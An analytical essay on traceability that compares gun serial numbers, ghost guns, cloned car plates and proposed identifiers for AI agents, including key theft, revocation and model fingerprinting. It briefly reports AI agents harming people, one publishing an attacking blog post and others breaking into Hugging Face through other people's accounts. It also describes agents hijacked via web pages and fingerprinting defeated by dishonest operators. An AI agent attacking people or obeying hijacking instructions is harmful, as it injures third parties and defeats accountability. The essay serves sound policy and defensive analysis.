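A plate reader can't identify a car without a plate, and ATF can't trace a gun that was never given a serial number. The failure rate of gun traces understates the problem, because police have little reason to request a trace that can't succeed. How much this matters depends on how many guns, cars and agents lack a usable mark, and on who uses those.

### Guns made outside the licensed industry

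A privately made firearm, or ghost gun, is a gun assembled outside the licensed industry, usually without a serial number. Police submitted 92,702 suspected ghost guns for tracing between 2017 and 2023, according to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*. That was 3.2 percent of all guns traced in those years, according to *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten, 2025). Submissions grew rapidly over the period, from 1,629 in 2017, or about 0.5 percent of traced crime guns, to 27,490 in 2023, or 5.4 percent.

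Submitting a ghost gun for tracing rarely produces a buyer's name. ATF asks police to do it anyway so that it can count these guns, and it believes police have recovered many more than they have submitted. The 5.4 percent figure is therefore probably too low. The growth is probably exaggerated, because some of it comes from police learning to recognize and report ghost guns.

Early ghost guns were typically pistols built from kits. The Gun Control Act's serial number requirement applies to licensed businesses, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains. Kit sellers treated their products as parts, not guns, so they sold them without serial numbers, background checks or sale records.

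An ATF rule that took effect on August 24, 2022 treated a kit as a gun if the buyer could readily turn it into a working one. The seller needed a license and had to put a serial number on the gun, run a background check on the buyer and record the sale. Licensed dealers also had to put a serial number on any finished ghost gun they took in. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025, but decided only that it was not inconsistent with the Gun Control Act on its face. Kits that take special tools or more expertise to assemble may still fall outside the rule, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*.

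It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced the number of ghost guns. Recoveries barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but ATF's total includes conversion devices, which are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire like a machine gun. Federal law classes them as machine guns even when nobody has installed them. Subtracting them changes the trend:

| Year | All privately made firearms submitted | Conversion devices | Everything else |
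| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Excluding conversion devices, recoveries fell by about 11 percent in the rule's first full year, after more than doubling in 2021. The true fall may be smaller, because another table in the same ATF report lists fewer conversion devices for 2022 and 2023. A fall would be expected if the rule had cut off part of the supply, but this is only one year of data, and at least 17 states had passed their own ghost gun laws by the time of the report. Kits sold before the rule were also still in circulation. The figures end more than a year before the Supreme Court's decision, so they can't show whether the decline continued.

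The problem had also spread. California accounted for 55 percent of submitted ghost guns from 2017 to 2021 but only 39 percent in 2022 and 2023. Its yearly average rose about two and a half times between the two periods, while the average for the rest of the country rose nearly fivefold. (ATF reports a smaller rise for California because it divided the state's total for five years by four.)

A rule on kits also does nothing about people who print their own guns, because they don't need a kit seller. In November 2021 investigators searched the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin who had been trading homemade guns for methamphetamine. They found several 3D printers, design files and a finished plastic pistol, which an airport-grade metal detector failed to detect.

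### Cars with lapsed or false records

The UK's Department for Transport estimates how many vehicles are unlicensed by observing traffic. For *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023), cameras recorded plates at 269 roadside sites in June and early July 2023. Statisticians compared the plates with licensing records, allowed for misreadings and weighted the results to reflect normal traffic. They estimated that 1.3 percent of vehicles in UK traffic were unlicensed, and that about 498,000 unlicensed vehicles were in use. The survey covers more than a million vehicles, whether or not police have ever stopped their drivers, so it avoids the bias that affects gun traces.

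"Unlicensed" here means nobody had paid the vehicle tax or claimed an exemption. The register may still list the right keeper. More than half of the unlicensed vehicles had been unlicensed for less than two months, and 35 percent had changed hands since the previous October, compared with 20 percent of licensed ones. Since 2014 the tax has ended when a car is sold, so a buyer who forgets to tax it is evading as soon as they drive it. DVLA can deal with most such buyers by sending a reminder or a fine. It collected £113 million in fines and penalties in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *DVLA accounts 2025-26*.

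For tracing, it matters more whether the register has a current keeper on record. It listed 22 percent of the unlicensed vehicles as "between keepers", meaning that the old keeper had given the vehicle up and no new one was recorded. Only 1 percent of licensed vehicles were between keepers, but there are far more licensed vehicles, so out of every 1,000 vehicles in traffic, about 10 licensed and 3 unlicensed ones had no current keeper on record. An estimate of how many cars police can't trace would therefore miss most of them if it relied on the tax figures.

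The survey covers only daylight hours and can't detect a plate copied from another car. Its results also depend on the quality of the records. The 2021 estimate was 1.9 percent, but the statisticians had assumed that vehicles whose owners had transferred a personalized plate online were evading tax. They corrected this in 2023 and warned against comparing the two figures.

Texas had a more serious problem with the temporary paper car tags that licensed businesses printed through a state computer system. Some of these businesses entered false details, printed genuine tags and sold them illegally, according to the Lamb County Leader-News' *New Texas license plate law takes effect*. A police officer who looked up such a tag could find a valid record with a false name.

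ABC13's *New law banning temporary, paper license plates takes effect July 1* reports that in 2021 at least 1.8 million cars had no real plates, which cost Texas $125 million a year in registration fees. In 2022, Grand Prairie police officer Brandon Tsai died in a crash while chasing a car with fraudulent plates. His police chief, Daniel Scesney, told lawmakers that fake tags were "the criminal instrument of choice" for drug dealers, smugglers and car thieves, CBS News reported.

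The legislature responded in 2023 with a law that replaced the paper tags with metal plates from July 1, 2025 (Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, *House Bill 718*). It delayed the change for two years so the department could build a system to distribute and track the plates. Metal is harder to counterfeit than paper, but the tracking probably matters more, because a dishonest dealer could print any number of paper tags but has to get metal plates from a stock the state can count.

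An agent registry that issued identifiers automatically, without checking names, could repeat the Texas mistake. Almost every agent might have a valid identifier, so the registry would look complete, but many of its records might not identify a real person or organization.

### Agents that nobody labels

The AI agent most like a ghost gun is an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. No deployer is involved, so the agent has no ID unless the user arranges one. A conscientious user can do that, since anyone with a web address can sign an agent's requests.

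Regulators would have fewer ways to limit unregistered AI agents than ATF had to limit ghost guns. Each new ghost gun needs more parts, so a rule for kit sellers can reduce the supply. But a user who downloads a model's files once can copy them and start as many instances as the hardware can run. In an Ohio case described by ATF, a suspect said he had been making guns since 2020 and had sold at least six receivers and four finished guns, whereas a person with an open-weight model could start ten agents in a minute.

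An agent can sometimes be traced even if its user runs the model themselves. Large models need expensive hardware, which many people rent, and the rental company has their payment details. A website's owner could trace the agent's IP address to that company, and police could then ask who the customer was. A small model on a home computer may reveal only the IP address of an internet connection, which several people might share.

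Measuring the share of unlabeled agents is harder than measuring the share of untaxed cars. Every car should have a plate, so a camera can count cars and check their plates at the same time. A website can count the requests that carry a valid signature, but an agent without one may look like a person using an ordinary browser. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of visits to a site are signed. If agents make 2 percent of the visits, every agent visit is signed, but if they make 60 percent, only one in 30 is. The site's owner may not know which is closer to the truth.

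Researchers could instead check whether each well-known agent identifies itself. That would give a firmer number, but it would cover only products that companies advertise and leave out self-hosted agents. It would also count an agent with a thousand users the same as one with ten million.

A rule requiring identifiers would also need to define an agent. ATF had to decide when a box of parts becomes a gun. Regulators would have to decide when a browser with helpful features becomes an agent, and companies would have a reason to design products that fall just outside the definition. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raises a similar question.

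### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to buy something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that a court ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts.

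On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. It concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

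Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than passively display pages. The court didn't choose between these descriptions, and it limited its ruling to hacking law and the facts before it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal charges. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and said Amazon could still regulate its site through its terms of service.

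Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, this time relying on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, which could be important because the ruling depended on the servers' behavior.

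Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Meta had also declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

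The missing information in these disputes is different from what was missing for Scott Shambaugh, who knew that an agent had attacked him but not whose it was. Amazon knows whose account an order comes from, even if an agent placed it, because its server gives the browser a cookie (a string that identifies the customer on later visits) when the customer logs in. Amazon wants Muse to label itself as software when it shops, and wants to be able to refuse it.

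Amazon blocked Muse without such a label, so a large company can evidently recognize some unidentified agents by other means. A small ticket seller may not have the staff or data to do the same. We also can't infer much about how many obscure agents get through from Amazon's success against a famous, widely used product.

The appeals court's approach leaves much to each website's terms. A driver can use the same plate on every public road in the country, but an agent's user might have to check a different rule on every site. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented alongside McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He warned that people could face serious legal risk just for not checking whether they had permission to visit a site.

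### A register that misses the wrong agents

Even an accurate count of unlabeled agents would not show how much a register helps against misuse. For example, a register could cover 95 percent of all agents but only 40 percent of those that people use for harm (both numbers are invented).

| | Registered | Unregistered | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All agents | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
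| Agents used for harm | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Share used for harm | 0.04 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.1 percent |

An official could truthfully announce that only one agent in 20 is unregistered, even though six in ten harmful agents are. Someone who combined the 95 percent coverage with the invented rates used earlier for the other three conditions of a trace (0.9, 0.8 and 0.5) would estimate that investigators could trace 342 of the 1,000 harmful agents to a responsible person. The right figure is 144, because only 40 percent of harmful agents carry a mark. Registering another 40,000 honest shopping agents would raise total coverage to 99 percent without making any harmful agent easier to trace.

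The two rates differ because people who plan to do harm have more reason than others to avoid registering. There are some signs of this among people with ghost guns. Of those found with one in 2022 and 2023 whose age police knew, 6 percent were under 18, too young to buy any gun from a dealer. Among ghost gun traffickers whose background ATF's investigators recorded, 32 percent were convicted felons, though 29 percent had no known criminal activity.

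But unmarked guns aren't clearly more likely to be linked to violent crime. In ATF's figures, about 6 percent of submitted ghost guns are linked to homicides or other violent offenses, while nearly 10 percent of gun traces in general follow a violent crime. The categories may not match exactly, and police submit ghost guns for somewhat different reasons. Still, the comparison gives a reason not to assume that unregistered things must be more dangerous than registered ones.

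Many of the untaxed cars in Britain probably belong to people who forgot to pay or had just bought the car. Accidents with AI agents may also involve users who meant no harm, so a shopping agent that reserves 400 seats by mistake is about as likely to be registered as any other. A register that covers 95 percent of agents might include nearly that share of the agents that cause accidents, but fewer than 40 percent of those used for fraud, especially if registration is voluntary.

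### Refusing or slowing unidentified agents

Supporters of identifiers reasonably reply that websites could refuse unregistered agents. In the invented example, an unregistered agent is about 28 times as likely as a registered one to be used for harm, so a website's owner has good reason to be suspicious. If every site refused unregistered agents, the sites would stop all 600 harmful ones but also turn away 49,400 harmless ones, or about 82 for each harmful one.

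Refusal would also change who registers. Most users of harmless agents could easily get an identifier, so fewer harmless agents would be turned away. Some criminals would register too, using false names or someone else's account, as Texas tag sellers used false details. If 300 of the 600 harmful agents got identifiers that way, refusal would stop only the other 300, and sites might trust the registered ones more than they should.

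An agent can pass for a person using an ordinary browser, so a website may not recognize the agents it wants to refuse. To exclude unidentified agents, it might have to ask every visitor to prove that they are human, which would burden people who have never used an agent.

Some legitimate uses of automated software depend on its not being recognized. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that joined Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity, describes a ProPublica investigation of Amazon's price rankings. The journalists used software that posed as a customer without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's algorithm was hiding the best deals from many customers. In a study of Airbnb, researchers used automated browsers to send inquiries to hosts and found that hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.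 If the inquiries had been labeled as sent by software, the hosts might have ignored them all or behaved better than usual.

The pairwise pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose would solve only part of this problem. They could keep a journalist's name from Amazon, but they would still reveal that the visitor was an agent, which may spoil a test that depends on the visitor looking like an ordinary customer.

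A label also makes it easier for a company to exclude people it finds inconvenient. The ACLU's brief (2026) cites an article by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who studied misinformation on Facebook until Facebook disabled their accounts. Price comparison services are also inconvenient to some companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites an estimate that airlines' success in undermining fare comparison services costs consumers $7.3 billion a year. Amazon's own shopping agent, Rufus, doesn't compare prices across sites, so Amazon has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep rival agents out.

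Both briefs argue against using hacking law to punish automated browsing, which is a different question from whether agents should carry identifiers. A site's operator can want to know who is visiting without wanting visitors imprisoned. But the briefs' examples show what people could lose if sites required identifiers for entry.

Slowing unidentified agents down would hinder legitimate users less. Suppose a site lets each agent open ten pages a minute. A researcher could still collect 3,000 prices in five hours, while an agent trying to reserve every seat in a theater would make slow progress. However, an abuser could divide the work among 100 unidentified agents, and the site might not realize that they belonged together. The site would then need to limit something harder to multiply, such as accounts or payment cards. Slowing agents down also does little when a single act is enough to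 cause harm, as with the blog post in which an agent attacked Shambaugh.

A site could leave its public pages open to everyone and ask for identifiers only where agents spend money or contact people, which is where Chan and colleagues suggested starting. Buyers already provide a payment card at checkout, so an identifier there would take away little anonymity. Journalists comparing prices could stop before checkout. The researchers who tested Airbnb hosts had to send messages, so a site would need some exception for work like theirs.

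## What happens when an identifier is removed, copied or stolen?

Besides ghost guns, which never had a serial number, police recover guns whose serial numbers have been removed. The removal is itself a clue, and a laboratory may still be able to read what is left of the number. A car with a copied plate, however, looks properly registered, and police who look up the plate will find someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

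### Guns with obliterated serial numbers

In 2000, police in eight large US cities submitted 28,558 handguns for tracing, and 2,705 of them (9.5 percent) had a serial number that had been wholly or partly obliterated, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Trace Reports (2000)* (2002). The share was 11.3 percent for semi-automatic pistols and 6.3 percent for revolvers. It was 11.2 percent for handguns taken from people aged 18 to 24 and 6.8 percent for those taken from older adults. ATF left out cities that had submitted fewer than 85 handguns with obliterated serial numbers, so the national share may have been lower.

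Other figures from that period are similar. For 1999, ATF's *General Findings* reports obliterated serial numbers on 9 percent of pistols and nearly 5 percent of revolvers in 11 cities. Kelly, in the US Treasury's 1997 collection of reports, *Youth Crime Gun Interdiction Initiative*, gives a preliminary range of 9 to 20 percent of recovered guns in selected communities.

It is harder to say how common these guns are now. According to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024), 48,601 of 1,922,577 traces between 2017 and 2021, or 2.5 percent, failed because the serial number was partial, incomplete or obliterated. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 9.5 percent because it includes rifles and shotguns and covers the whole country. It also counts incomplete numbers that nobody had tried to remove, as ATF clarified in a March 2024 correction,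 but it leaves out guns whose numbers a laboratory restored, because those traces could go ahead.

Removed serial numbers now stop fewer traces than poor paperwork does. In the same five years, 137,765 traces failed because police sent an incomplete or invalid description of the gun, and 95,395 failed because a dealer had no record of it.

Nobody seems to know how often laboratories succeed in restoring a number. Kelly wrote that restoration was often possible but gave no rate, and ATF's reports for 1999 and 2000 gave none either. ATF said that some police departments didn't know restoration was possible, while others lacked the resources. The method depends on the metal. According to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, techniques that use magnetic fields work only on magnetic metals. Laboratories must use acids on guns made of materials such as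 zinc or aluminum, and these typically reveal the number for only a few moments.

Examiners can also misread a restored number. In *Misidentifications of Alphanumeric Characters in Serial Number Restorations*, Waszczuk compiled the results of 16 proficiency tests and found that participants read the same characters differently. If two characters in a serial number could each be read in two ways, there are four possible numbers. An examiner can rule out any that don't fit the gun's make and model, but a plausible wrong reading could lead police to the buyer of another gun.

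### Who removes the number?

Police can use a serial number to trace a gun to its buyer, who is often not the person who fires it. Someone who buys guns to resell to criminals therefore has a strong reason to remove the numbers. ATF calls an obliterated number a key indicator of trafficking, because it shows that someone who handled the gun expected it to be used in a crime or recovered by police.

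If ATF is right, guns with obliterated serial numbers should be unusually likely to come from multiple sales, the bulk purchases that dealers must report. ATF checked this for handguns that dealers sold and police traced in the same year.

| Handguns sold and traced in the same year | 1999 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guns with an obliterated number | 35 | 52 |
| Of those, guns from a multiple sale | 18 (51 percent) | 14 (27 percent) |
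| Share from a multiple sale in the comparison group | 22 percent of all handguns | 20 percent of handguns with an intact number |

The link was strong in 1999 and weak in 2000. ATF found that 14 of the 52 guns from 2000 came from multiple sales, compared with about 10 expected at the ordinary rate of 20 percent. It called the difference substantial, but with so few guns it could easily be chance. Over both years, 32 of the 87 guns (37 percent) came from multiple sales, which supports ATF's suspicion but not Kelly's earlier statement that a "very high percentage" of such guns did.

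ATF needs a gun's serial number to look up its sale, so all 87 guns must have had numbers that someone could restore or still partly read. If traffickers remove numbers more thoroughly than other people do, many of their guns are missing from the table and the real link is stronger than it shows.

### The ban on possessing such guns

Under US law it is a crime to knowingly possess a gun with a removed, obliterated or altered serial number, if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. ATF's report for 2000 gives the penalty as five years in prison. Police can therefore charge the person holding the gun even if they never learn who bought it.

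In October 2022 Joseph Goodwin, a federal judge in West Virginia, ruled that the ban on possessing guns with missing serial numbers violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy covered the decision in *Requirement of Serial Numbers on Guns Violates Second Amendment*. That headline overstates the ruling, because manufacturers still had to put serial numbers on new guns.

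The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision in 2024, holding that the Second Amendment doesn't protect these guns because they are not in common use for lawful purposes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. That November, another federal appeals court upheld a conviction under the same law, reasoning partly that the ban doesn't stop anyone from possessing any type of gun. A person who wants a particular pistol for self-defense can buy it with the number intact.

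A ban on removing identifiers from AI agents would be harder to enforce than the ban on obliterating a gun's serial number. An officer can see the damage where a serial number was obliterated, but a request stripped of its agent's identifier looks the same as one from an agent that never had an identifier. The removal may also be no one's fault, because a server that relays the request can drop part of it for technical reasons. Unless the law required every agent to carry an identifier, a prosecutor would have to show that the agent in question previously had one.

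### Cloned cars and copied plates

In VIN cloning, criminals give a stolen car the identity of a similar car that someone legitimately owns. A buyer who looks up the VIN finds a clean record, because the record belongs to the other car. If police later discover the fraud, they can seize the car, and the buyer may lose both the car and the money.

A register can detect cloning when two cars appear under one VIN. But each US state keeps its own register, so two states could register different cars under the same number without noticing. Congress created a national title information system in 1992 partly to let states check with one another before issuing a new title.

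License plates are easier to misuse because they aren't permanent. In the Mesa trial of plate readers, some of the matches were to stolen plates, not stolen cars. The owner of a stolen plate can see that it is gone and report it, but someone whose plate has been copied still has the original and may not learn of the copy until a fine arrives for a road they have never driven on.

A copied plate is worse than a missing or unreadable one. If a driver flees a crash in a car with no plate, police know they haven't identified anyone. With a copied plate, they have the name and address of an innocent keeper. Detectives may spend days investigating that person while the real driver becomes harder to find, and the keeper has to prove that the car was elsewhere. People who trust the register will also be slower to believe the keeper.

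Guns can produce false leads too. ATF warns in its 2024 report that homemade guns may carry counterfeit or duplicate numbers, or markings on other parts that police mistake for a serial number. In its later report on crime gun tracing, ATF says that some police departments destroy the frame of an unwanted gun and sell the remaining parts, which occasionally have the gun's serial number on them. A homemade gun built from those parts can therefore carry the number of a gun that no longer exists.

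Plate readers can sometimes expose a copied plate by recording it in two distant cities a few minutes apart. Websites could similarly check whether an agent's identifier arrives from two networks at once. That would be weaker evidence of copying, because a car can be in only one place, while a legitimate agent may run on several servers.

### Three attacks on an agent's identifier

Chan and colleagues named three ways an attacker could misuse an agent's ID. In tampering, the attacker alters the ID on its way to the recipient. In ID spoofing, the attacker makes up an ID and claims that a real issuer created it. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different instance. All three have counterparts among guns and cars.

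| Attack on an agent's ID | Equivalent for a gun or car | What can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | Altering characters in a serial number or on a plate | An encrypted connection, or a signature that covers the ID |
| ID spoofing | A counterfeit plate with a made-up number | The issuer's signature on the ID |
| Instance spoofing | A cloned VIN or copied plate | Proof with each request that the sender holds the right key |

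The encryption that websites already use for private connections protects against tampering between the agent and the site. The issuer can guard against ID spoofing by signing each ID, since an impostor can't produce a valid signature without the issuer's private key. Counterfeit license plates are harder to detect because a driver or pedestrian can't check whether a number is real.

The issuer's signature alone doesn't stop instance spoofing. Suppose a deployer signs a statement that an identifier belongs to Maria's shopping agent. A dishonest shop that receives the statement could copy it, signature included, and attach it to its own agent. The signature would still be valid because nobody had changed the statement.

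To prevent this, the statement could name a public key, and the agent could sign every request with the matching private key. The shop would see the signatures but could not make new ones. Chan and colleagues suggested borrowing from C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, to tie an ID to each output of an instance.

A cryptographic signature can't correct a false record. The fraudulent Texas paper tags would have passed a cryptographic check because they came from the state's own system. Chan and colleagues likewise distinguish verifying an ID from checking that the information in it is accurate.

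### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

A private key is data, and anyone who copies it can sign as its owner. The recipient can't tell the copier's signature from the owner's, because a signature depends only on the key and the message. The owner still has the original and may notice nothing, like the keeper of a car whose plate has been copied.

A company can keep its key in a security chip that prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the computer may still be able to use the chip to sign requests. An attacker who hijacks an agent through a web page doesn't need the key either, since the agent will sign the harmful request itself. The identifier, the key and the instance are then all genuine, but the instructions came from the attacker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face posed a related problem, because they worked through other people's accounts.

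Owners may also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues thought many would hesitate, because a borrower could do lasting damage to the reputation attached to an ID. They also pointed out that someone with an ID could buy a product for someone without one, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. Straw purchasers do the same with guns, and no improvement to the serial number would stop them.

Chan and colleagues warned that relying heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against users, who may lack the money or expertise to show where the system failed. They concluded that an ID should probably not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. Signatures make this warning more important, because a court might treat a valid signature as proof of who gave the order.

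A driver accused because of a copied plate can look for an alibi, such as a receipt from another town or a camera that recorded the car at home. An agent's user has no comparable way to show where the agent was, so the best defense would be the deployer's logs, if they show that the user's agent never sent the disputed request. Those logs could therefore be as useful to innocent users as to their accusers. Someone who runs an agent at home can offer only their own logs, which an investigator may suspect them of editing.

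### Cancelling a stolen identifier

Unlike a serial number, a digital key can be revoked (cancelled) by its owner. In the signed-request scheme that Meunier and Major describe, a company publishes its public keys at its own web address. If a thief copies one of the private keys, the company can replace the matching public key. Websites that check the address will then reject requests signed with the stolen key.

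A website can check an agent's key at every request, whereas guns and license plates are checked less often. Police can list a gun's serial number as stolen, but the gun still fires, and a private buyer may never check the list. If someone copies a license plate, the motor vehicle agency can cancel the number and give the innocent keeper a new one, but the copy can stay on the road until a camera or an officer checks it.

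A company can revoke a stolen key only after someone notices the theft. Suppose a thief copies a company's key at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the company notices at 9 a.m. on Thursday and immediately takes down the public key. A website that stores a copy of each public key for 24 hours might accept the thief's requests until Friday morning, 96 hours after the theft. Refreshing the copy every hour would reduce that to 73 hours. Noticing the theft on Tuesday morning would help more, reducing it to 48 hours even if the website still refreshed its copy only every 24 hours.

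A company can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing its keys every day, whether or not it suspects a theft. A stolen key then stops working within a day. But an intruder who still has access to the company's systems can copy the new key too.

Revocation also lets a principal whose agent has done something harmful cancel the key and claim that a thief had been using it, as a straw purchaser may claim that a gun was stolen. Investigators would need to know when the principal cancelled the key and when each request arrived. The receiving website's log would help establish when requests arrived, because the principal can't alter it. But honest victims often report thefts late too, so timing alone won't show whether the principal is telling the truth.

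Chan and colleagues wrote that, ideally, everyone with access to an ID should be able to see when it has been compromised. This matters for old records as well as new requests. If a ticket seller complains about an agent in May, and the agent's owner learns in June that someone stole the key in April, the complaint should carry a warning so that the next company to look up the agent doesn't blame the owner for what the thief did.

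### Recognizing a gun without its number

Police can sometimes recognize a gun by the marks it leaves on cartridge cases, the metal casings that many guns eject when they fire. Since 1997 ATF has run a network that stores images of these marks from shooting scenes and recovered guns. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023) explains that software compares the images and suggests potential matches. A firearms examiner can then compare the actual casings to confirm the match.

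By December 2023 the network held about 6.5 million pieces of evidence and had generated about 1.06 million leads, according to Dettelbach. These figures don't show how many cases police solved. Among traced pistols for which the network had ballistic evidence from 2019 to 2023, 14 percent were linked to at least one shooting. The share for all crime guns could be quite different, because police departments vary in what they submit.

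Suppose casings from a shooting in March match casings from another in June. Detectives can combine witness accounts and camera footage from both cases, even without a gun or a suspect's name. If police find the pistol in August, they can link it to both shootings, and its serial number may lead to a buyer. They still need to find out who held the pistol in each shooting, since it may have been two different people.

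Ballistic imaging partly makes up for a missing serial number because it works on ghost guns and on guns with obliterated numbers. It is less useful if the results arrive late. William King and colleagues evaluated the ballistic imaging network in 2013 and found that investigators typically received reports of confirmed matches more than three months after the crime. ATF has since developed a system that gives local police information on linked shootings in near real time.

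From 2000, Maryland required manufacturers to supply a test-fired casing from each new handgun sold in the state, so that police could match a casing from a crime scene to a gun they didn't have. The state ended the program in 2015, after collecting more than 300,000 casings and spending about $5 million without using the database to solve a single case.

Finding the right casing in such a database is difficult partly because there are so many candidates. If the software wrongly flagged one casing in 10,000 as similar to the one from the crime scene, a search of 300,000 casings would return about 30 wrong candidates, and an examiner would have to check each of them. A search of 5,000 casings from shootings in the same city would have only about a 39 percent chance of returning any wrong candidates. In 2008 the US National Research Council advised against building a national database of new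 guns, partly because software would have difficulty picking out the right casing among so many similar ones.

Maryland's database also left out many crime guns. According to ATF, 53 percent of the crime guns that police recovered in Maryland between 2017 and 2021, and that ATF could trace to a source state, came from another state. That figure includes rifles and shotguns as well as handguns, but it suggests that even a perfect matching system would have missed many of the guns police recovered.

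### Stamping a code on the casing

Microstamping is meant to let police get a gun's serial number from a fired casing and start a trace without recovering the gun. The manufacturer engraves a tiny code inside the pistol, usually on the firing pin, and the pistol stamps that code onto each casing as it fires.

California passed the first microstamping law in 2007. It took effect in 2013 and applied to new models of semi-automatic pistol. Manufacturers said the technology didn't work well enough and stopped introducing new models in the state. A federal judge blocked the requirement in 2023. California responded with a law that would require dealers to sell only microstamping pistols from 2028 if officials found the technology workable. New York and New Jersey passed their own laws in 2022.

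Tests have given microstamping limited support. Howitt, Tulleners and Beddow's *UC Davis Microstamping Study* found that the codes' legibility varied with the gun, the ammunition and the type of code. It recommended more testing before California made microstamping compulsory.

State laws would have the same gap as Maryland's database. Among traced guns with a known source state, 80 percent of those recovered in New York and 82 percent in New Jersey came from other states. A code on a casing would also lead to the same first buyer as the gun's serial number. And someone could pick up a casing at a shooting range and leave it at a crime scene, casting suspicion on the wrong owner.

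### Recognizing a model from its behavior

A language model can be identified by its wording. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained software to guess whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Clues to the source remained even after another model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text.

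LLMmap, a method Dario Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2025, identifies an unknown model by asking it a set of chosen questions. With as few as eight questions, it could distinguish 42 versions of language models with over 95 percent accuracy, even when the models were running under different hidden instructions. But the method requires a model that answers questions. A shopping agent may only click buttons and fill in forms, which would give a ticket seller little text to analyze.

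Both results come from tests with a fixed list of candidates. Software that must choose one of five names will choose the wrong one if the real source isn't among them. Investigators face a much longer list, because developers keep releasing new versions and users make their own variants of open-weight models. A method can be trained to answer "none of these," but it then needs testing on models that weren't used to train it.

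The results are worse when someone is trying to avoid recognition. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Anshul Nasery and colleagues, 2025) examined ten methods that developers could use to prove that someone was running a copy of their model. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether these fingerprints survived ordinary changes, such as further training. Nasery and colleagues instead acted as a dishonest operator and defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. They didn't attack Sun's or Pasquini's methods, which might hold up better. But a high score on models that nobody is trying to hide is weak evidence that a method would work against an operator with a reason to hide one.

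Even a perfectly reliable method would identify only the AI model, which is like learning only a gun's make and caliber. ATF reports that Glock 9mm pistols made up nearly 12 percent (119,483) of the crime guns that police recovered in 2022 and 2023 and had traced. A detective who knows that a shooter used one can rule out many other guns but still doesn't know who the shooter is. Similarly, a popular AI model may have millions of users, and all their agents share its habits.

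Ballistic imaging relies on marks that distinguish one pistol from another of the same model. Agents that run on the same AI model have fewer such differences, because their parameters are identical. They differ in their instructions, tools and history, all of which an operator can change in a minute. If two operators gave their agents the same instructions, the agents' behavior might be impossible to tell apart.

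An investigator who recognizes the model can still work out whom to ask. If a harmful message came from a model that only one company runs, that company can search its logs for the same text around the time the message was sent and may find the customer's account. The search could also show that the investigator guessed the wrong model. This doesn't work for an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, because its developer has no logs of that use.

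## Does being traceable deter misuse?

Restoring a serial number or revoking a stolen key helps only after somebody has misused a gun or an agent. An identifier would be worth more if it kept people from trying. The usual way to reason about this comes from economics. Someone weighing up a crime will hold back if the gain is smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty:

gain < chance of being caught × penalty

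Suppose a user could make $1,000 by having an agent buy concert tickets under false names and resell them. If the authorities catch everyone who tries this, a penalty of just over $1,000 makes the scheme unprofitable. If they catch one person in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10,000.

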